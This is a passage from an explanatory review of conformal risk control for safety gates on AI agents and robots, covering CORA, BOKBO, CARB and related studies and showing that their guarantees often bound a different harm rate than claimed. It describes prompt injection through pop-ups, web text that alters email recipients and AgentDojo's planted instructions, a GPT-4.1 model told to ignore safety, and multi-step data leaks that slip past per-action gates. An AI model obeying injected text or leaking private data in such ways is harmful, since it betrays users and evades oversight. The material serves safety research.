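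In one experiment, the Primary was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, instructed to ignore safety. The Guardian was a rule that picked the reply with the lower severity label, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 3 (the worst violations). The researchers used 3,552 prompts from a public dataset, each with two replies, and kept only cases where the more helpful reply was not the safer one. The loss was the severity of the chosen reply minus that of the safer one. They calibrated on 500 prompts, tested on another 500, and repeated this 30 times.

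| Severity budget | Average excess severity | More helpful reply chosen | Guardian consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 0.68 | 51.9% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 0.57 | 47.5% | 19.0% |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 32.5% | 71.7% |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 21.4% | 91.8% |
| Guardian alone | 0 | 15.6% | 100% |

Average severity stayed within every budget. The system also chose the more helpful reply 1 to 4 percentage points more often than a mixture that consulted the Guardian at random. However, meeting the budget of 0.10 required consulting the Guardian for nine prompts in ten. The Primary agreed with the human annotators about which reply was more helpful only 51.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so its scores poorly predicted what people found helpful in these cases.

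The severity budget has the same weighting problem as the example of the fires and drinks. A budget of 0.10 permits an excess of one level on 10 percent of prompts or of three levels on 3.3 percent. The budget also limits only how much more harmful the chosen reply is than the safer one. If both replies are dangerous, choosing the less dangerous one has a loss of zero. A robot calibrated this way could meet a budget near zero and still carry out harmful actions if its planner listed no safe ones.

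The system can also remove a good option before the Guardian sees it. In a second experiment, a small model answered factual multiple-choice questions and a larger one served as the Guardian. With a budget of 25 percentage points of lost accuracy, the system was right 62.1 percent of the time when the Guardian had to choose from the reduced set and 68.7 percent when it could choose from all four answers. Narrowing the options had the opposite effect in the image study described earlier, where the people choosing were less accurate than the model that narrowed their options.

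### Prediction sets for risk-averse agents

Conformal risk control requires a planner's makers to decide in advance how a prediction set leads to an action, such as asking for help whenever the set has two members. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) ask which rule an agent should follow to avoid bad outcomes. The agent has a table of utilities, numbers that measure how good each action is in each possible state of the world. The rule must guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, the utility of the chosen action will be no lower than a stated level. The best rule is the one with the highest stated level on average.

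They build a prediction set of possible states and choose the action with the best worst-case outcome within that set. The table gives two examples with invented utilities. In the first, the robot is unsure whether a bowl is plastic or metal, and in the second, whether a person wants a Coke or a Sprite. In each example, both possibilities are in the prediction set.

| Action considered | Utility if right | Utility if wrong | Utility of asking | Decision |
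|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the bowl | 10 | 0 | 7 | asks |
| Bring the Coke | 10 | 8 | 7 | brings the Coke |

KnowNo's robot would ask in both cases, because both sets have two members. Under this rule, the robot asks only when a mistake would be worse than the trouble of a question. An agent that maximised expected utility would heat the bowl without asking if it thought the bowl was 90 percent likely to be plastic, because heating it would have an expected utility of 9.

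Kiyani and colleagues prove that a risk-averse agent can do as well with well-designed prediction sets as with full probabilities. Any policy that promises a utility level defines a set of states in which its action reaches that level. The promise holds exactly when the true state is in this set, so keeping the promise with 98 percent probability is equivalent to 98 percent coverage. Choosing the action with the best worst case in the set then does at least as well as the original policy. An agent that maximises average utility needs calibrated probabilities instead.

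The best sets depend on the utilities as well as the probabilities, so a single confidence threshold generally would not produce them. Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, estimates how much utility the agent would lose from extra coverage in each situation. It assigns more coverage where that loss is smallest and uses calibration data to adjust the overall amount. The coverage guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, although the promised utility will then be lower.

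The researchers tested Risk-Averse Calibration on chest X-rays with four possible conditions and four responses. They built the utility table with the help of AI. In the table, doing nothing about a COVID-19 case has a utility of 0, further testing has 8 and quarantine has 10. A policy that maximised average utility did nothing in more than 60 percent of COVID-19 cases. With α = 0.02, Risk-Averse Calibration reduced that share to below 10 percent, while average utility fell by less than 5 percent.

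The guarantee limits how often utility falls below the stated level, but not how far it falls. At α = 0.02, utility can fall below that level in up to 2% of cases, and every one of those cases could involve a fire. A limit on average loss accounts for severity, but it allows a few large harms in place of many small ones.

The guarantee is also an average over all the agent's actions, so it could fail much more often when the robot heats something than when it fetches a drink. Kiyani and colleagues left guarantees for each action to later work, and *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) addresses this.

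## Which rate of harm a gate bounds

A 1 percent limit on harm can mean very different things, depending on what the 1 percent is a share of. This matters most for a gate, a rule that lets an agent's proposed action run or stops it, according to a calibrated threshold on a risk score. Four rates are easy to confuse:

- The per-proposal rate is the number of harmful actions that run, divided by all the actions the agent proposes, including those the gate stops.
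- The per-execution rate divides the same number by the actions that run.
- The miss rate is the share of dangerous proposals that the gate lets through.
- The episode rate is the share of episodes in which at least one harmful action runs.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions over 50 episodes, and 20 of the actions are harmful. The gate lets 100 actions run, including 10 harmful ones, each in a different episode.

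| Rate | Harmful executions | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per proposal | 10 | 1,000 proposals | 1% |
| Per execution | 10 | 100 executed actions | 10% |
| Miss rate | 10 | 20 dangerous proposals | 50% |
| Episode rate | 10 | 50 episodes | 20% |

Two divisions connect the rates for single actions:

per-execution rate = per-proposal rate / share of proposals that run

miss rate = per-proposal rate / share of proposals that are dangerous

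Conformal risk control applied to single actions, with a loss of 1 for each harmful execution and 0 otherwise, bounds only the per-proposal rate of harm. A gate can lower that rate without distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones. For example, a gate that blocked nine in ten actions at random would cut the rate by 90 percent, but the actions that ran would be as likely to be harmful as before.

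### CORA, a gate for phone agents

Feng and colleagues designed CORA for agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. It checks each action before the agent carries it out:

1. A risk model called the Guardian receives the user's goal, the current screen, the recent history and the proposed action, and gives the action a risk score between 0 and 1. It is a vision-language model that the researchers fine-tuned on 1,588 labelled examples.
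2. If the score is at or below the calibrated threshold, the action runs.
3. If not, a second model, the Diagnostician, explains the risk and chooses a follow-up. It can abort the task, ask the user to confirm, or have the agent reconsider.

Both models treat the user's original goal as fixed and any text on the screen as evidence, not instructions, so that a malicious pop-up can't redirect the agent. At one fixed threshold, this rule cut harmful executions from 5.58 to 1.30 percent of proposals.

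The threshold comes from conformal risk control, with harmful executions as the loss. The formula averages this loss over every calibration proposal, including those the gate stops, so α limits the rate of harmful executions per proposal. It doesn't support Feng and colleagues' claim that setting α = 0.01 ensures that on average at most 1 percent of autonomous actions are harmful.

The harm rate among proposals is close to the rate among executed actions if the gate lets most actions run. In a test on 1,075 proposals with a 5 percent budget, 90 percent of actions ran. Harmful executions were 2.4 percent of proposals and 2.7 percent of executed actions. But if the agent moved to riskier work and the gate stopped 90 percent of its actions, the same budget would allow up to half of the executed actions to be harmful.

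The budget also doesn't cover what happens after the gate stops an action. The percentages in that test correspond to 26 harmful actions among 967 executed. When the researchers included the Diagnostician's decisions at the same threshold, 61 of 1,003 executed actions were harmful. That is 5.67 percent of proposals, which is above the budget. If both results come from the same proposals, the Diagnostician released 36 of the 108 actions that the gate had stopped, and 35 of those 36 were harmful. A rule-based substitute for the Diagnostician led to 95 harmful executions. On the same assumption, there were between 95 and 134 dangerous proposals in total, so the gate alone had a miss rate of 19 to 27 percent.

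### CORA on Phone-Harm

Feng and colleagues also built a benchmark, Phone-Harm, with 150 harmful and 150 harmless phone tasks. The harmful half divides equally into misuse by the user, malicious text on the screen, and mistakes by the agent. An AI judge labels each step as harmful or not, using only what is known at that step. These are the results for the harmful half, where all four systems use an agent called AutoGLM:

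| System | Harmful executions, of all steps | Harmful executions, of executed steps | Steps executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 3.58% | 6.42% | 44.4% |
| Second model as critic | 4.30% | 7.97% | 46.5% |
| Keyword rules | 24.37% | 22.59% | 47.5% |
| CORA | 4.37% | 5.34% | 79.8% |

Harmful steps made up a slightly larger share of all steps for CORA than for the ungated agent, but a smaller share of executed steps. On the full benchmark, the share of executed steps that were harmful was almost equal, at 2.44 percent for CORA and 2.48 percent for the ungated agent. The last column, which the paper calls "goal achievement", is the share of steps executed, so it doesn't show how many tasks the agents completed.

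Some of these figures are inconsistent. The per-execution rate divides the same harmful executions by fewer steps than the per-proposal rate does, so it can't be lower. Yet it is lower for the keyword rules and for two other agents in the full table. Differences of about a point are therefore weak evidence for or against the gate. The conformal guarantee also doesn't apply to these tests, because people wrote the tasks independently of the calibration data.

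MobileRisk, an existing benchmark, measures the miss rate more directly. CORA flagged 76 percent of the risky cases, missing about a quarter, while the ungated agent flagged 44 percent. CORA also flagged 54 percent of the safe cases.

### BOKBO's definition of harm

Some robot policies generate several candidate movements and carry out the one that a scoring model ranks highest. The robot carries one out even if every candidate is unsafe. In *BOKBO*, Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) added a gate that can reject the highest-ranked candidate. They tested it in simulation on tasks such as picking up a ketchup bottle.

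The researchers count a movement as harmful mainly if its contact force exceeds a limit. With a limit of 50 newtons for every task, 45 percent of movements counted as violations. But expert demonstrations also exceeded 50 newtons in 92 percent of attempts to handle butter. The researchers therefore gave each task its own limit, set 10 newtons above the 99th percentile of the experts' peak forces and never below 50 newtons, and the violation rate fell to 8.6 percent.

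Only the definition of harm changed between these two figures, not the robot's behaviour. The new limits range from 50 newtons for cream cheese to 260 for butter, which is above the 200 newtons that SafeVLA-Bench forbids. Expert demonstrations show how much force a task normally takes, but a normal force can still damage something. The rates listed for the ten tasks average 4.9 percent, so it is also unclear how the 8.6 percent figure weights the tasks.

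### Confidence that tracks the wrong thing

The policy's confidence in the chosen movement and the disagreement among the candidates were available as risk scores without extra work, but neither predicted violations. Their correlations with violations had absolute values of 0.05 and 0.01, while both had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of random noise used to create the candidates. The researchers had created the candidates by adding this noise to a single movement, so disagreement measured the noise rather than the policy's uncertainty.

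When the candidates came from the policy's own randomness, the correlations with violations rose to 0.25 and 0.20. Singh and colleagues got higher correlations by training a small network to predict violations from camera images, the robot's position, the proposed movement and the task. The network's correlation with violations was 0.38 when the candidates came from the original noise method and 0.40 when they came from the policy's own randomness. The network works only for the policy it was trained on.

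### Does BOKBO's calibration support its bound?

The theorem in *BOKBO* is about the per-execution rate:

P(violation | movement runs) ≤ ε.

However, the calibration formula divides the number of movements that both run and violate the limit by the number of all calibration decisions, which gives the per-proposal rate. The proof applies the standard result for conformal risk control as if it covered only executed movements. For executed movements, this calibration supports only a weaker bound, ε divided by the share of movements that run. The bound for KnowNo's singletons is of the same kind.

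A gate with a useless score shows why the stated bound can fail. Suppose 8.6 percent of movements are violations and the risk score is a random number. With ε = 0.05 and plenty of data, calibration lets about 58 percent of movements run. Executed violations are then 5 percent of all decisions, as the formula allows, but they are still 8.6 percent of the movements that run. (The printed formula also selects the lowest threshold that meets the condition, which would stop every movement. It needs the highest.)

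In the experiments, the gate used the trained network and did much better than it would have with a random score. With ε = 0.05, it let 78 percent of movements run, and 2.7 percent of those were violations in the median test. This per-execution violation rate was at most 5 percent in 86 percent of random splits of the data.

The 86 percent figure doesn't show whether the stated bound holds, because a limit on an average rate allows some splits to exceed it. Each split also had only about 58 executed test movements, so three violations were enough to exceed 5 percent. With 78 percent of movements running, calibration supports a bound of about 6.4 percent rather than 5 percent.

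In a larger test with 1,250 decisions, BOKBO's violation rate stayed within 5 percent in 94 percent of splits. A threshold tuned on held-out data, without a guarantee, had a similar median violation rate (3.4 percent, compared with 3.1 for BOKBO). But it was less reliable: its range reached 14.3 percent, compared with 6.1 for BOKBO.

A single threshold worked less well for some tasks than for others. For the ketchup task, the rate stayed within 5 percent in only 71 percent of splits. Setting a separate threshold for each task raised the worst task's figure to 93 percent, but the share of movements that ran fell from 80 to 74 percent. Each task had about 38 calibration decisions, too few for the formula to allow even one executed violation at ε = 0.05, so each threshold had to stop every violation seen in calibration for its task.

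The gate was less reliable under unfamiliar conditions. When the researchers added more noise to the candidates than they had during calibration, violations rose to 8.7 percent of executed movements. When they left ketchup out of training, the violation rate for ketchup stayed at or below 5 percent in 42 percent of splits.

### How to bound harm among executed actions

A valid per-execution bound needs a loss that takes account of how often the agent acts. Angelopoulos analyses such a loss for classifiers that can decline to answer. For a gate, it would be

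- 1 for a harmful action that runs;
- 0 for a harmless action that runs;
- α for an action that the gate stops.

The average loss is at most α exactly when at most a share α of the actions that run are harmful. With α = 0.01, the gate in the opening example has an average loss of (10 + 900 × 0.01) / 1,000, or 0.019. This is above α, even though the gate's rate of harm per proposal is 1 percent.

Stopping a harmless action raises this loss from 0 to α, so more caution can increase it, and ordinary conformal risk control doesn't apply. Angelopoulos proves that the expected loss is at most α + β, where

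β = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (N + 1).

K measures how unstable the threshold is. It is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking of scores when one example is left out. Makers can estimate its average by resampling their calibration data.

With α = 0.05, 400 calibration examples and an average K of 2, β is about 0.0095. A per-execution bound requires dividing β by the share of actions that run, a step missing from the published corollary. Adding α to the result gives a limit of about 6.2 percent if the gate lets 80 percent of actions run, and 14.5 percent if it lets 10 percent run.

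Other methods aim to bound this rate. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) calibrates a classifier to meet one target for the risk among accepted cases and another for the share of cases it accepts. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a single guarantee for both quantities, and contrasts this guarantee with methods that bound the expected loss over all cases.

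### When danger is rare

When dangerous proposals are rare, a gate can have a low per-proposal rate and still have a high miss rate. If 1 percent of proposals are dangerous, a gate that limits the per-proposal rate to 1 percent can let every dangerous one through.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, study a related problem in software agents that call tools. When an agent sends an email, text from a web page may legitimately influence the body field, but it should never change the recipient field. Fields that set a target, such as a recipient or a payment account, were about 12 percent of all fields in their data, so a 1 percent budget for all fields can allow violations in about 8 percent of target fields. In one test with a 10 percent budget, the gate allowed violations in only 2.9 percent of all fields, but these included every target field that an attacker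 had altered.

To fix this, the researchers set a separate threshold for each kind of field. With a 1 percent budget, this kept violations at or below 0.3 percent of target fields across six models. The risk score in that test had access to the attacker's text, which a real gate would not have. Some fields were also too rare to calibrate. Passwords and other credentials had at most 22 calibration examples per split, and a 1 percent budget requires 99.

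### Warning systems that limit missed alarms

The warning systems mentioned earlier bound the miss rate directly, because their makers calibrate on dangerous cases alone. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Rachel Luo and colleagues design such systems to warn a driver or a robot's operator. Their goal is

P(warning | unsafe situation) ≥ 1 − ε.

A model forecasts what will happen and gives the situation a safety score, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car. The designers collect the scores of past situations that turned out to be unsafe, and the system warns unless a new situation scores higher than nearly all of them. By the usual ranking argument, applied only to unsafe situations, this limits the share of these situations that get no warning.

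The guarantee doesn't depend on how common unsafe situations are, so makers can collect more unsafe examples than would occur in normal use. At ε = 0.05 they need at least 19, and Luo and colleagues find that about 30 are enough in practice. With M unsafe examples, any rule that keeps the guarantee and uses only the ranking of scores must give false alarms in at least a fraction 1 − (M + 1)ε of safe situations, which is half of them when M = 9 and ε = 0.05.

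In tests on recorded driving data with 50 to 70 unsafe examples, missed alarms stayed within the guaranteed limit, and the system gave false alarms in well under 1 percent of safe situations. The researchers also used the method to predict failed grasps by a robot:

| Risk score | Limit on missed alarms | Missed alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| Trained model | 10% | 10% | 4% |
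| Random numbers | varied | within the limit | 90–95% |

As with prediction sets, an uninformative score keeps the guarantee but makes the system useless. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a later method that learns from safe examples as well as unsafe ones, which reduced false alarms in a test with 25 unsafe robot trajectories. With that many unsafe examples, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/26, or about 4 percent.

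A limit on the miss rate doesn't limit total harm. If dangerous situations rise from 20 to 400 per 1,000, a 5 percent miss rate allows 20 missed alarms instead of one. Misses can also cluster, because the guarantee applies to each situation separately. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters less to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, than to a company with a large fleet.

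### CARB and harm over an episode

Some harm appears only when several actions combine. An agent might read a private certificate, copy part of it into a note, and later email the note to an outsider. A gate that looks only at the email may see nothing wrong with it. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, therefore charge harm to the whole episode. Their basic method, CARB (Conformal Agent Risk Budget), works as follows:

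1. The makers run the agent without a gate and record complete episodes.
2. A scoring rule rates the risk of each proposed action, using the earlier actions and their results.
3. For each possible threshold, a program finds the first action that the gate would have rejected. The episode ends there, and a person or a sandbox takes over.
4. The episode's loss is 1 if any harmful event happened before that point and 0 otherwise.
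5. The makers choose the threshold by conformal risk control, counting each episode as one example.

Raising the threshold lets each episode run longer, which cannot reduce harm, so the standard guarantee applies. The guarantee limits the average probability that a harmful event occurs in a new episode before the gate stops the episode. As in KnowNo's calibration on whole episodes, the actions within an episode may depend on one another in any way.

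The recorded episodes are valid for calibration because the gate doesn't affect the agent until it stops the episode. They wouldn't be valid for CORA's follow-ups, because an agent that has to reconsider an action may behave differently afterwards. Calibrating with follow-ups would require new recordings.

### A per-step budget that hides harmful episodes

Yu and colleagues tested CARB on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does ordinary office tasks while some of the text it reads contains malicious instructions. They recorded 984 episodes each from the language models Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B. In each of 200 random splits, they used half the episodes for calibration and half for testing.

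For comparison, they built a gate with a per-step budget. It divides each episode's harm, 0 or 1, by the number of actions executed, so a leak in a five-action episode counts as 0.2.

| Model | Budget | Per-step gate: harm per step | Per-step gate: episodes with harm | No gate: episodes with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
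| Qwen3 | 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The per-step gate met its budget at all four settings, but at three of them harm occurred in as many episodes as with no gate. Judging from the figures, harmful episodes typically had only about five executed actions. In longer episodes, the same amount of harm would produce an even lower per-step rate.

Yu and colleagues built this gate themselves, so the comparison does not test CORA. The gate also used only the current action, while CARB's scoring rule could use earlier ones, so missing information could partly explain the poor results. The low per-step figures, however, follow from the division alone.

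At a 5 percent budget, the episode-level gate with shortened context, described below, reduced harmful episodes to 3.5 percent for Qwen2.5 and 4.1 percent for Qwen3. But it stopped about half of all Qwen2.5 episodes and 99 percent of Qwen3 episodes. Qwen2.5's task completion rate fell from 44 percent without a gate to about 17 percent with one.

### Does it matter which history the gate sees?

G-CARB, the graph-based version, scores a proposed action using only the earlier records connected to it, for example by a shared file identifier or copied text. In the certificate example, it keeps the records of reading the certificate and writing the note but drops those of unrelated work. The harm calculation still covers every executed action.

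At a 5 percent budget, this raised the share of tasks that Qwen2.5 completed by 10 percentage points compared with a gate that saw the full history. But a random selection of the same number of records did about as well. The likely reason is that the scoring rule adds fixed amounts of risk for any private data or suspicious text in view, even if it is unrelated to the proposed action, so removing any records lowers the score. The AgentDojo results therefore support giving this scoring rule less history, but not choosing that history by its connections.

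The connections did matter in episodes that the researchers constructed for the purpose. One set mixed leaks with harmless episodes that looked similar, such as reading a private file and then sending a public one. All the gates stopped every leak, but they differed in how many harmless episodes they stopped:

| What the scoring rule sees | Harmless episodes stopped |
|---|---|
| Connected records (G-CARB) | 0% |
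| Full history | 33% |
| Random records, same number | 67% |
| Current action only | 67% |

In another constructed set, a gate that saw only the current action did as well as G-CARB.

All the harm figures depend on automatic rules for detecting harmful events, which nobody has checked against human judgement. The privacy rule, for example, flags exact copies of planted markers. If an agent paraphrased a private document before sending it, the rule might miss the harm, and the episode would count as safe in both calibration and testing.
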